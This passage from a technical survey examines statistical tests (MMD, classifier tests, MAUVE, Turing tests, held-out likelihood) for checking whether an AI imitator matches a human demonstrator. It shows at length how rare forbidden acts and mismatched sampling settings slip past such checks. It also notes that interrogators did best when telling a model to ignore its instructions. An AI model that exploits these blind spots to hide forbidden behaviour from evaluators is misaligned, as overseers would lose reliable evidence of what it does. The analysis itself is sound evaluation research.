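Many researchers once believed that kernel tests worked well in high dimensions, a belief that Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) traced to several misunderstandings in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. One came from a correct theorem, which states that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks as 1/√n in every dimension. It can still be hard to tell whether MMD² is zero, though people tend to assume that this is easy for any quantity that is easy to estimate. For example, an estimate of MMD² can be accurate to within 0.001 and still fail to distinguish 0.0004 from zero.

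The published simulations were also hard to compare because they varied in how the difference between P and Q changed with dimension. Some shifted Q by 1 in every coordinate and found that power hardly fell, while others shifted it by 1 in a single coordinate and found that power fell quickly. In the first design, the KL divergence is d/2, so the problem gets easier with every added coordinate. At d = 1,000, the divergence is 500 nats and MMD² is still near 0.29, compared with 0.0004 in the second design.

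Reddi and colleagues proposed *fair alternatives*, which keep the KL divergence constant as the dimension grows. They chose KL because it appears in general lower bounds on the number of samples any test needs, and they did not suggest estimating it from data.

They then measured power on fair alternatives over a wide range of bandwidths. For normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in one coordinate, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth, and the median heuristic did best. Power also fell at every bandwidth when one coordinate had a variance of 4 instead of 1. It fell again for Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, tested with a Laplace kernel, but bandwidths much larger than the median worked better. In the Laplace case, MMD² shrinks exponentially with the dimension d under the median heuristic, but only as 1/d with the best bandwidth.

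A companion paper gives an explicit formula for a cheaper version of the test, which compares each sample with only one partner. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, prove that for a shift δ and a variance of σ² in each coordinate, its power approaches

Φ( √n |δ|² / √(8dσ⁴ + 8σ²|δ|²) − z ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5 per cent level. The bandwidth does not appear, provided it is at least of order √d. In the example with d = 1,000 and 100 samples on each side, the power is about 6 per cent, barely more than the rate of false alarms. Raising it to 90 per cent takes about 69,000 samples on each side, compared with 280 for the version that uses every pair.

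### Which differences remain detectable

In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of samples are about equally far apart. For two samples from N(0, I) with d = 1,000, the squared distance averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 89, so with the median bandwidth most similarities lie between 0.35 and 0.39. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is almost linear in squared distance, and the average of a linear function of squared distance depends only on the means and the total variance. Other differences between P and Q affect MMD only through the kernel's slight curvature.

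Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out how many samples are needed to detect those fainter effects. They describe differences by *moments*, which are averages of products of coordinates. The first moments are the means, the second give the variances and covariances, and the third include measures of skew. The table gives their results for N total samples, with the corresponding powers of d when d = 1,000.

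| If N grows more slowly than | The test detects mainly differences in | Value at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| d^(1/2) | Means and total variance | 32 |
| d^(3/2) | Means and covariances | 32,000 |
| d^(7/2) | The first four moments | 3 × 10^10 |
| d^(11/2) | The first six moments | 3 × 10^16 |

These are rates of growth with unspecified constants, so the last column gives only a rough idea of scale.

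One of Yan and Zhang's simulations shows how large a difference the test can miss. They compared samples from two distributions in d = 50 dimensions, one with normal coordinates and the other with Poisson coordinates, all with mean 1 and variance 1. When the sample sizes were small compared with d^(3/2) (about 350), the test rejected equality little more often than it would by chance. But a Poisson variable is always a whole number, and a normal variable is one with probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1, the KL divergence is infinite, and a single draw is enough to tell the distributions apart.

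Gao and Shao looked for conditions under which power approaches 100 per cent. If the squared difference in means, summed over coordinates, is proportional to the dimension d, the test succeeds however fast d grows. If that sum is only of order √d, it is enough for d to grow more slowly than the sample size N. In one of their examples, where the means are equal and the covariances differ slightly, it is enough for d to grow more slowly than √N. If the means and covariances are all equal, the limit on d lies between N^(1/5) and N^(1/3), depending on the size of the remaining differences. At d = 1,000, those limits correspond to between 10^9 and 10^15 samples. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Yan and Zhang find that a difference in third moments can be partly detectable with d as large as N^(2/3).

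Gao and Shao also cite earlier work showing that, when the dimension is much larger than the number of samples, permutation tests based on MMD can fail if every coordinate has the same distribution under P and Q, which differ only in how the coordinates combine. An imitator that used every phrase as often as the employee does, but in the wrong situations, would differ from the employee in this way.

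Both papers assume that the coordinates are only weakly related, at least after some rearrangement or mixing. The coordinates that describe real texts are often strongly correlated, so a thousand of them may behave like a few dozen independent ones. The test could then do better than the figures for d = 1,000 suggest. An evaluator can check this by simulating differences of a known size in the actual data.

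### Attempts to recover the lost power

Trying several bandwidths protects against a bad choice. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) describes software that combines MMD tests at ten bandwidths. In the Gaussian example, combining tests would help an evaluator who had kept g² at 10, but it could not improve much on the median bandwidth. Yan and Zhang found that in high dimensions the choice of bandwidth does not affect power against a shift in means, as long as g² is of order d. Smaller bandwidths within that range did give more power against differences in covariance.

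A second proposal is to discard the noisiest part of the comparison. Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, split MMD² into contributions from separate directions in the kernel's feature space and keep only the leading ones, which a finite sample can estimate well. They report higher power than existing MMD tests in simulations, particularly in high dimensions. This helps only if the difference lies in the directions they keep. Behaviour that occurs once in a million replies contributes almost nothing to the variation in a sample, so its effect probably lies mostly in the directions they drop.

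Two tests that need less computation than a permutation test help by allowing larger samples, though neither removes the effect of dimension. A permutation test repeats its calculation for every random division of the data. Gao and Shao avoid this by dividing the estimate by its estimated standard deviation and comparing the result with a normal distribution. With 25 samples on each side and 50 dimensions, their test gave false alarms about 6 or 7 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee, 2025) modifies the estimate itself so that it follows a normal distribution in large samples, with a small loss in power.

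An evaluator can also learn the kernel, usually by training it on half of the data to emphasize the difference between P and Q, then running the test on the other half so that training cannot create a false difference. In the Gaussian example, with 200 samples from each distribution and d = 1,000, an evaluator who estimates the direction of μ from the first half gets mostly noise. The difference along that estimated direction in the second half is only about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for an ordinary MMD test on all the samples. Learning the direction therefore makes the test worse in this example.

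The result reverses if the difference is confined to one coordinate and the learner looks for differences of that kind. In the first half, the affected coordinate differs by about seven standard deviations, while the other 999 seldom differ by more than four. The learner will almost always pick the right one, and the second half will then confirm the difference. A learned kernel therefore helps when its designers correctly guess what kind of difference to expect, and if the test finds nothing, that may only mean they guessed wrong.

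### Comparing embeddings of text

For language, the important differences are presumably differences in meaning. Developers can train a network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An MMD test on embeddings can detect a change of tone or topic with far fewer samples than a test on the words.

If such a test finds a difference, the difference is real, because applying the same embedding to P and Q cannot make equal distributions unequal. A failure to find one is evidence only about what the embedding preserves. Suppose the imitator writes the same refund letters as the employee but changes one digit of every customer's account number. Every letter is wrong, and the total variation distance is close to 1. But if the change moves each embedding by 1 per cent of the bandwidth g, the MMD is at most 0.01,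 because with a Gaussian kernel two samples a distance r apart have feature lists at most r/g apart.

The evaluator could add account numbers to the description, along with any other detail that might matter. But each addition raises the dimension, so the test needs more samples to detect a fault in any one detail.

### What a small MMD implies about KL

MMD has one advantage over total variation and KL because its estimation error does not depend on the dimension. With enough samples, an evaluator can put an upper confidence limit on MMD for texts of any length, which makes an equivalence test possible.

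An upper limit on MMD² places no upper limit on the KL divergence in either direction, so a small MMD cannot support a safety guarantee that requires a small KL divergence. A lower limit on MMD² is also a lower limit on both the forward and the reverse divergence, for kernels with values between 0 and 1. For these kernels, MMD² is at most twice the square of the total variation distance, and by Pinsker's inequality that quantity is at most the KL divergence in either direction. If an evaluator shows that MMD² is at least 0.001, both divergences are at least a thousand times the target.

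Suppose the employee does something once in a billion replies that the imitator never does, and they otherwise behave identically. The forward divergence is infinite. With a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, MMD can't exceed √2, and here it is at most a billionth of that, about 1.4 × 10^-9, which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero.

The same happens with errors that matter more for safety. Suppose the imitator does something forbidden in one reply in a thousand and otherwise matches the employee exactly. The reverse divergence is infinite, but MMD² is at most 2 × 10^-6. With 10,000 replies from each side and the noise from the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, the standard deviation of the estimate is 3.3 × 10^-6. The test would probably miss the problem, even though the imitator's sample would contain about ten forbidden replies that a reader could notice.

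An upper limit on the MMD does restrict some averages. For any fixed text, such as a known fraudulent letter, the average similarity of the imitator's replies to that text can exceed the employee's average by at most the MMD. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and every fraudulent reply has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the letter. If the employee's replies have almost no similarity to it, at most about 1.1 per cent of the imitator's replies can be fraudulent. With the median bandwidth, however, samples at the median distance have a similarity of 0.37. If the employee's average is also 0.37, the bound rises to 42 per cent.

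To lower even the more favourable bound to about one in a million, the evaluator would need an upper limit on MMD of about 10^-6, which takes on the order of 10^12 samples. The bound would still cover only replies that the kernel treats as similar to that letter.

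## Classifiers and human judges as tests of imitation

Classifiers and human judges are both *distinguishers*, procedures that try to tell imitator output from demonstrator output. A classifier learns from examples what separates the imitator's text from the demonstrator's, whereas a kernel fixes in advance which texts count as similar. People can judge conversations without training.

### The classifier two-sample test

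*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test in which the evaluator labels every sample by its source, shuffles the samples and splits them into two parts, trains a classifier on the first part, and compares its accuracy on the second with chance. If both sources have the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on average on samples it has not seen. With n test samples, its accuracy is then approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

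The accuracy also gives a lower bound on total variation distance. Let A be the set of texts that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The classifier is right about a demonstrator's text with probability P(A), and about an imitator's text with probability 1 − Q(A). Its *balanced accuracy* a is the average of these, so

a = 1/2 + [P(A) − Q(A)] / 2.

The total variation distance is at least P(A) − Q(A), which equals 2a − 1.

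Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 5,000 letters by the refund employee and 5,000 by the imitator, and the classifier labels 5,300 of them correctly. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 10,000) = 0.005, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 0.52 to 0.54. The lower end of that interval implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in either direction is then at least 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 nats, which is 3,200 times the target for a whole episode.

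If the classifier is right only 5,000 times, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51. This limits P(A) − Q(A) to about 0.02, but only for the set A defined by this classifier. For example, a classifier without access to the account records would do no better than chance against the imitator that writes wrong account numbers.

A better classifier might find the difference, but it usually needs more training data, which leaves fewer samples for the test. Even a small network can do well, however. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, using a network with 20 hidden units. It detected the difference in every run with 216 test papers, while an ordinary MMD test detected it in 91 per cent of runs.

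### The best possible distinguisher

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the best distinguisher compares the probabilities P and Q give to a text. Its advantage over guessing is half the total variation distance between P and Q. By Pinsker's inequality, this advantage is at most √(KL/8), so at the target KL of 10^-6 nats, no classifier or human judge could be right about more than 50.035 per cent of episodes. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, a test at the 5 per cent level needs about 17 million episodes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an advantage that small.

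A classifier that outputs probabilities gives more information than one that outputs only verdicts. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the fact that an ideal classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities times a known constant, which is 1 when there are equal numbers of samples. If the imitator grants a refund with probability 0.60 and humans do so with probability 0.70, the classifier would then put the probability that a granted refund came from the imitator at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70), or 46 per cent, which is odds of 0.60 to 0.70.

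Averaging the logarithm of P/Q over the employee's replies would give the forward KL divergence without requiring the entropy. But a trained classifier only approximates P/Q, and its errors can make the average too high or too low. Guaranteed lower bounds on the divergence computed from N samples of each distribution cannot exceed ln N. A classifier's failure to tell the two distributions apart does not give an upper bound on the divergence.

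Programs that detect machine-written text also can't calculate P, though they can often calculate Q for a given text. Koike and colleagues show that many detectors substitute something else for P. Binoculars uses a second language model, while DetectGPT compares a text's probability with the probabilities of slightly altered versions.

Koike and colleagues found that methods that are good at detecting machine-written text also tend to be good at detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between performance on the two tasks. Machine-written text and training text both have unusually high probability under the model. A detector may therefore misclassify human text that leaked into the training data as machine-written, so an evaluator needs human records that the model wasn't trained on.

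### Base models and MAUVE

Base models, which developers train only to predict text, come closest to people in comparisons of this kind. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their assistant-tuned versions. They gave each model the start of a real conversation and had it write the person's next message.

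Their main measure of similarity between human and machine messages was *MAUVE*, which takes four steps:

1. A fixed network converts each message into an embedding.
2. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into bins of similar messages. Let p and q be the shares of human and machine messages in each bin.
3. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture r = λp + (1 − λ)q and calculates KL(p||r) and KL(q||r). The first is large if people write things the model rarely writes, and the second if the model writes things people rarely write.
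4. The program plots exp(−c KL(q||r)) against exp(−c KL(p||r)) for all λ, where c is a constant. The score is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the shares match in every bin, and close to 0 if no bin contains both kinds of message.

| Conversations | Number of contexts | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 1,024 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat (people talking to an AI) | 1,024 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
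| LMSYS-Chat (people talking to an AI) | 1,024 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ (task dialogues) | 807 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp (planning a trip) | 306 | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

Kang and colleagues emphasise scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on the first three collections. The exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. All the base models did much worse on the task dialogues, where the person has a specific goal. On MultiWOZ, the tuned versions of two Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions.

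A score of 0.97 may be about the highest this test can give. The software's automatic setting makes roughly one bin for every ten messages, or about 100 bins for 1,024 messages. Chance alone would then produce a divergence of about 0.1 nats between the bin shares of two sets of human messages. With c at its usual value of 5, a rough calculation gives these two sets a score of about 0.97. A real difference of 0.01 nats, which is 10,000 times the target, would be hard to detect against that noise.

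Binning also discards every difference between messages in the same bin. A letter with the wrong account number would almost certainly fall in the same bin as the correct letter. The mixtures cannot show infinite divergences, because r gives some probability to everything in either sample, which keeps KL(p||r) at or below ln(1/λ).

Kang and colleagues embedded only the new message, without the conversation before it. If the human replies were shuffled among the conversations, the score would still be perfect because the set of replies would be the same, even though nearly every reply would answer the wrong question. Another of their measures uses some context by labeling each turn in MultiWOZ by its function, such as requesting information or thanking, and comparing how often short sequences of these labels occur. For the Mistral base model, the distance from people was 0.18 for single turns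 and 0.33 for sequences of three, although some of that increase may be sampling noise.

The same model had a MAUVE score of 0.97 on WildChat, but its loss there was about 1.28 nats per token on people's messages and 2.19 on its own. A perfect imitator would not have this gap. Memorised human messages could explain part of the gap, but the MAUVE score does not show it.

### Tuned assistants

Tests distinguish tuned assistants' writing from human writing much more easily. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared texts by seven tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with human texts in five *registers*, or varieties of language: spoken conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. The human texts all predate the release of ChatGPT. For each one, the models received a description of its setting or content, such as a paper's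 title and abstract, and wrote their own version.

The researchers cut the texts to about 400 tokens and counted 67 linguistic features in each, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from other words. They then calculated MMD² between 600 human and 600 machine texts. To estimate the variation due to chance, they repeatedly compared two sets of human texts, which almost always gave values below about 0.0025. Every model's MMD² was above the human range in every register, even with up to three human examples in the prompt. Larger models did not consistently produce texts closer to the human ones.

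Nieth and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same features. The table adds the smallest total variation distance that each accuracy implies, before allowing for sampling error.

| Register | Accuracy | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 0.988 | 0.98 |
| News | 0.954 | 0.91 |
| Academic writing | 0.951 | 0.90 |
| Fiction | 0.923 | 0.85 |
| Instructions | 0.920 | 0.84 |
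| All five together | 0.881 | 0.76 |

These figures pool all seven models, so at least one model must be as far from the human writers as the table shows. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the distance for spoken conversation implies a divergence of at least 3 nats per 400-token text, which is three million times the target for a whole episode. The models used longer words than people did in every register.

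A classifier can also pick up differences in how researchers prepared the samples. For example, Nieth and colleagues inserted substitute names into human transcripts from which the names had been removed. This probably had little effect on their results because their features describe grammar and vocabulary, but a classifier that read the full text might learn to recognise the substitutes. High accuracy shows that the samples differ, but researchers still have to check whether the difference comes from behaviour.

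Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, tested GPT-4 with a method that requires no training. It pools the embeddings of human and machine texts, finds the nearest neighbours of each human text, and counts how many are human. If there are equal numbers of human and machine texts and both come from the same distribution (P = Q), about half the neighbours should be human. If the two kinds of text never mix, all the neighbours will be human.

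On abstracts of academic papers, this test and most of the alternatives rarely missed the difference once the samples were moderately large. The formula for the false-alarm rate was inaccurate on real embeddings, so Zakharov and colleagues shuffled the labels instead, as in a permutation test. In simulations with 250 samples on each side and up to 2,500 dimensions, their method detected changes in variance best, but MMD was better at detecting changes in the mean.

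Neither study tested base models. Nieth and colleagues left them out because such models tend not to follow instructions, but they cite earlier work in which a base version of Llama, continuing human text, was much closer to people than the tuned version.

### People as distinguishers

In the *Turing test*, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. The interrogator messaged the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

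Some of the models received a prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, tested whether the interrogators could recognise an obvious machine. The table shows how often the interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 | 73% |
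| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably identify the human, and conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama both pass with the persona prompt. But as a two-sample test, the GPT-4.5 result is strong evidence of a difference between the machine and people. Kang and colleagues point out that interrogators who choose the machine about 70 per cent of the time are distinguishing it from people quite well but applying the wrong label. Someone who had seen the undergraduate results and reversed every verdict in the Prolific study would have identified the human in 111 of 147 games.

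The results also give a lower bound on total variation distance. Across both groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4.5's success rate runs from 67 to 78 per cent. Reversing the judges' verdicts would therefore identify the human at least 67 per cent of the time, so the total variation distance between the two possible arrangements of witnesses is at least 2 × 0.67 − 1, or about 0.35. Replacing the two witnesses one at a time turns one arrangement into the other, so the distance between a human witness and GPT-4.5 is at least half of this, or 0.17. The divergence is then at least 0.06 nats per conversation, which is 60,000 times the target.

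Kang and colleagues suggest how a machine can seem more human than people do. If judges find some replies more human-like than others, a machine that always gives the most human-like reply will be judged human more often than real people, whose replies vary. Improving at this test in this way makes the machine worse at reproducing the variety of human behaviour.

Llama's result with undergraduates is closer to an ordinary pass, but it does not show that Llama is close to people. Llama won 49 of 108 games, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 36 to 55 per cent for its success rate, so the interrogators' true accuracy could be as high as 64 per cent. The interrogators could usually tell ELIZA, a crude imitation, from a real person, but they still chose ELIZA in almost a quarter of games.

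The interrogators' questions may explain some of these mistakes. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but they seldom tried either. Chance-level accuracy could therefore mean either that the machine resembles a person or that the interrogator asked uninformative questions.

### From a few minutes to a whole episode

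Even an ideal judge can fail to tell an imitator from a human in a short conversation and succeed easily in a long one, because divergence adds up. After seeing one refund decision, the best possible judge correctly identifies whether the employee or the imitator made it 55 per cent of the time. If the decisions are independent, this rises to about 86 per cent after 100 decisions and 99.97 per cent after 1,000. The divergence over 10,000 tokens could therefore still be large even if a judge fails over eight messages.

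Rare acts are harder still to catch. If the imitator does something forbidden in one conversation in a million, the chance that it will do so at all in 254 games, the number GPT-4.5 played with its persona, is only 0.025 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the act at least once, someone would have to read about three million conversations, which would take 750 years of full-time work at half an hour each.

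Three million episodes are enough only if the reader recognises the act as forbidden on sight. If it looks like something the employee might occasionally do, the evaluator also needs to show that the employee does it less often. With equal numbers of episodes from each, five occurrences by the imitator and none by the employee would be reasonable evidence, since if both did it equally often, all five would come from the imitator only one time in 32. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the imitator do it at least five times, the evaluator needs about nine million episodes from each.

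Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such acts. If the imitator otherwise matches the employee exactly, the best classifier is right 50.00005 per cent of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test would need about nine trillion episodes to detect that reliably, because it compares the accuracy with the variation expected from random guessing.

These numbers also hold only if the test conversations resemble those in which the imitator will work. If the forbidden act is sending a customer's refund to the wrong account, and the imitator can do this only when connected to the payment system, five-minute chats without that connection will not reveal it, however many are run.

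## When likelihood and sample quality disagree

Scoring an imitator on human text and reading what it writes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed this with two simple constructions. They were writing about image models, but both constructions also work for text.

### A perfect model hidden in noise

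Imagine a system that makes one random choice at the start of each episode. With probability 0.01 it behaves exactly as the demonstrator would, and with probability 0.99 it writes random tokens until the episode ends. If N is the distribution of the noise, then Q = 0.01 P + 0.99 N. Since Q(x) is at least 0.01 P(x) for every episode x,

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln 100.

The average loss on a human episode is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, above the lowest possible loss. For an episode of 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0005 nats per token, even though 99 of every 100 episodes the system produces are noise. Theis and colleagues credit this argument to van den Oord and Dambre. They note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

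The extra loss is small because the human text soon shows which choice the system must have made. If the noise is uniform over 50,000 tokens and the first human token has a probability of 8 per cent under P, that one token raises the probability of the human mode from 1 per cent to 98 per cent. After that, the system predicts almost exactly as the demonstrator does. If the system chose again at every token, the extra loss could reach 4.6 nats per token, or 46,000 nats per episode, which any evaluator would notice.

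If the demonstrator never writes noise, a system that writes it in a fraction w of episodes has a forward divergence of exactly −ln(1 − w). This w is the largest fraction that the bound Q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) allows at that divergence.

| Share of episodes that are noise | Forward divergence per episode (nats) | Per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 10^-10 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0000010 |
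| 50% | 0.69 | 0.000069 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.00046 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.00092 |

The target of 10^-6 nats rules out the 99 per cent mixture by a factor of 4.6 million, but evaluators in practice can't measure precisely enough to rule it out. With a billion independent tokens, they can measure the loss to within about 1 nat per episode. That would be enough if they knew the entropy, but even the corrected Chinchilla floor has a standard error of 300 nats per episode. Rounding can also hide the difference, because the mixture raises a loss of 2.5 nats per token to only 2.50046, which is 2.500 to three decimal places.

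Anyone who reads a single episode will discover the problem 99 per cent of the time.

### Replaying the training set

The opposite case is a lookup table that stores a million of the refund employee's real letters and sends one at random. Every letter is genuine, so someone judging them one by one finds nothing the employee would not write. But the table assigns zero probability to any letter it doesn't store, so a single new letter in the test set makes the held-out loss infinite.

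The lookup table has infinite forward divergence because it misses most of what the employee does, and the noisy mixture has infinite reverse divergence because it does things the employee never does. Reading samples catches the second kind of failure, but it corresponds more closely to the *reverse cross-entropy* than to the full reverse divergence. The reverse cross-entropy is the average surprise of the imitator's output to someone who knows P. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the main measure of sample quality. The reverse divergence equals the reverse cross-entropy minus the imitator's own entropy. If the employee's letters have 250 nats of entropy, the lookup table's reverse cross-entropy is also about 250 nats, but its own entropy is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Its reverse divergence is therefore about 236 nats, all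 of it due to lost variety that a reader can't see in any single letter.

A sample of about 1,200 letters has an even chance of containing a matching pair, which a patient reader could notice, but small alterations to each letter would hide the repeats. Comparing samples with their nearest training examples is also unreliable. In Theis and colleagues' experiment with photographs, shifting an image by two pixels was enough to change which training image was nearest to it.

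A system can also combine the two constructions. If it replays genuine letters 99 per cent of the time and uses an ordinary language model for the rest, its loss is at most 4.6 nats per letter above the ordinary model's. Someone who reads 30 of its letters has a 74 per cent chance of seeing only genuine ones. The letters that the ordinary model writes still have whatever faults they had before.

### Why developers change the distribution

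Training by prediction tends to produce imitators that do things humans wouldn't, rather than imitators that leave out things humans do. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give the example of a driver who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. Their imitator can learn only a single bell curve of steering angles with a fixed width. Minimising the forward divergence, as ordinary behaviour cloning does, centres the curve between the two directions, so the imitator often hits the tree. Minimising the reverse divergence centres it on one side, so the imitator avoids the tree but loses half of the driver's behaviour.

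A language model can give "left" and "right" separate probabilities, so it need not make this mistake. But it gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step. Meister and colleagues consider a model whose least likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.001 per step. A 200-token text then has a nearly one in five chance of containing at least one of these tokens, after which it may become incoherent. For a 10,000-token text, the chance is 99.995 per cent. If people never wrote these tokens, the probability the model gives them would add only 10 nats to the forward divergence over all 10,000 tokens.

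Developers therefore usually adjust the probabilities before sampling. *Temperature* raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that top-k and top-p truncate the distribution, whereas temperature leaves every token possible.

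For example, after "We have approved your", the refund employee writes "refund" 90 per cent of the time, "request" 10 per cent of the time, and never "loan".

| Distribution | "refund" | "request" | "loan" | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – |
| Imitator, unmodified | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.074 | Infinite |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.163 | Infinite |
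| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0.105 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes unauthorised loans ten times rarer, but the forward divergence more than doubles because "request" also becomes too rare. A top-p threshold of 0.9 removes only "loan" and reduces both divergences. A threshold of 0.8 also removes "request", which makes the forward divergence infinite even though every sentence the imitator writes is one the employee might have written.

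Lowering the temperature can also bring an imitator closer to the demonstrator. The imitator that grants, refuses and asks for a receipt with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 is less decisive than the employee. Lowering its temperature to 0.7 changes these probabilities to 0.702, 0.201 and 0.097, and reduces its forward divergence from 0.0227 to 0.00005 nats.

Truncation could in principle support a safety guarantee. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is genuine, meaning that people would sometimes write it, although this necessarily discards some genuine tokens too. In the three-word example, the imitator never overestimates a word's probability by more than 0.07, so any word it gives more than 0.07 must be genuine. An evaluator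 relying on this guarantee would need to know the largest overestimate in any context, and the held-out loss doesn't limit that because it is an average.

### Scoring one system and running another

*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) says that researchers usually report *perplexity*, the exponential of the held-out loss, for the distribution before truncation, because truncation can make the loss infinite. Some add a small constant to every probability to keep perplexity finite, but this creates a third distribution. Neither method measures the truncated distribution that the text is sampled from.

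A developer could make the forward divergence finite by switching truncation off in 1 per cent of episodes and leaving the other 99 per cent unchanged. By the mixture argument, the divergence would then be at most 4.6 nats above that of the untruncated model.

A model can look better than it is when its variety and quality are measured under different sampling settings. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, criticise studies that took a model's perplexity as evidence of variety but judged its quality from the output of beam search, which looks for high-probability text. Together the two results suggest that the model is both varied and good, when it may be only one or the other at any given setting. Tuning a model as an assistant changes the probabilities themselves, so a loss measured on the base model does not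 apply to the tuned model.

### How far sampling settings move text from human writing

Common sampling settings exclude a substantial share of the words people choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human fiction, news and encyclopedia articles, and counted how often the sampling rule would have discarded the writer's next token. On average, top-k with k = 10 would have discarded 18 per cent of tokens, while top-p would have discarded 8 per cent at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.9 per cent at 0.95. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42 per cent of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12 per cent of tokens in function words.

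Even at the lowest of these rates, 3.9 per cent, a human passage of 100 tokens would have only a 2 per cent chance of containing no excluded tokens if exclusions were independent. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may depend on one another, so the true chance could be higher. Still, nearly every human episode of 10,000 tokens probably contains something the truncated model cannot generate, which puts the total variation distance close to 1.

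Truncation excluded a share of human tokens about equal to the total probability it removed. The models therefore gave the discarded tail roughly the right total probability, though they may have spread it over the wrong tokens. In the same analysis, top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.8 per cent of human tokens, while discarding only tokens below a fixed probability of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 per cent.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, compared 2,000 human texts with versions that Llama-3.2-3B wrote under 37 settings. They measured vocabulary as the average number of words before the share of distinct words falls below 72 per cent, so a higher figure means less repetition.

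| Source of text | Perplexity | Vocabulary measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 94.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 38.5 |
| Temperature 1.0 (unmodified) | 38.1 | 121.4 |
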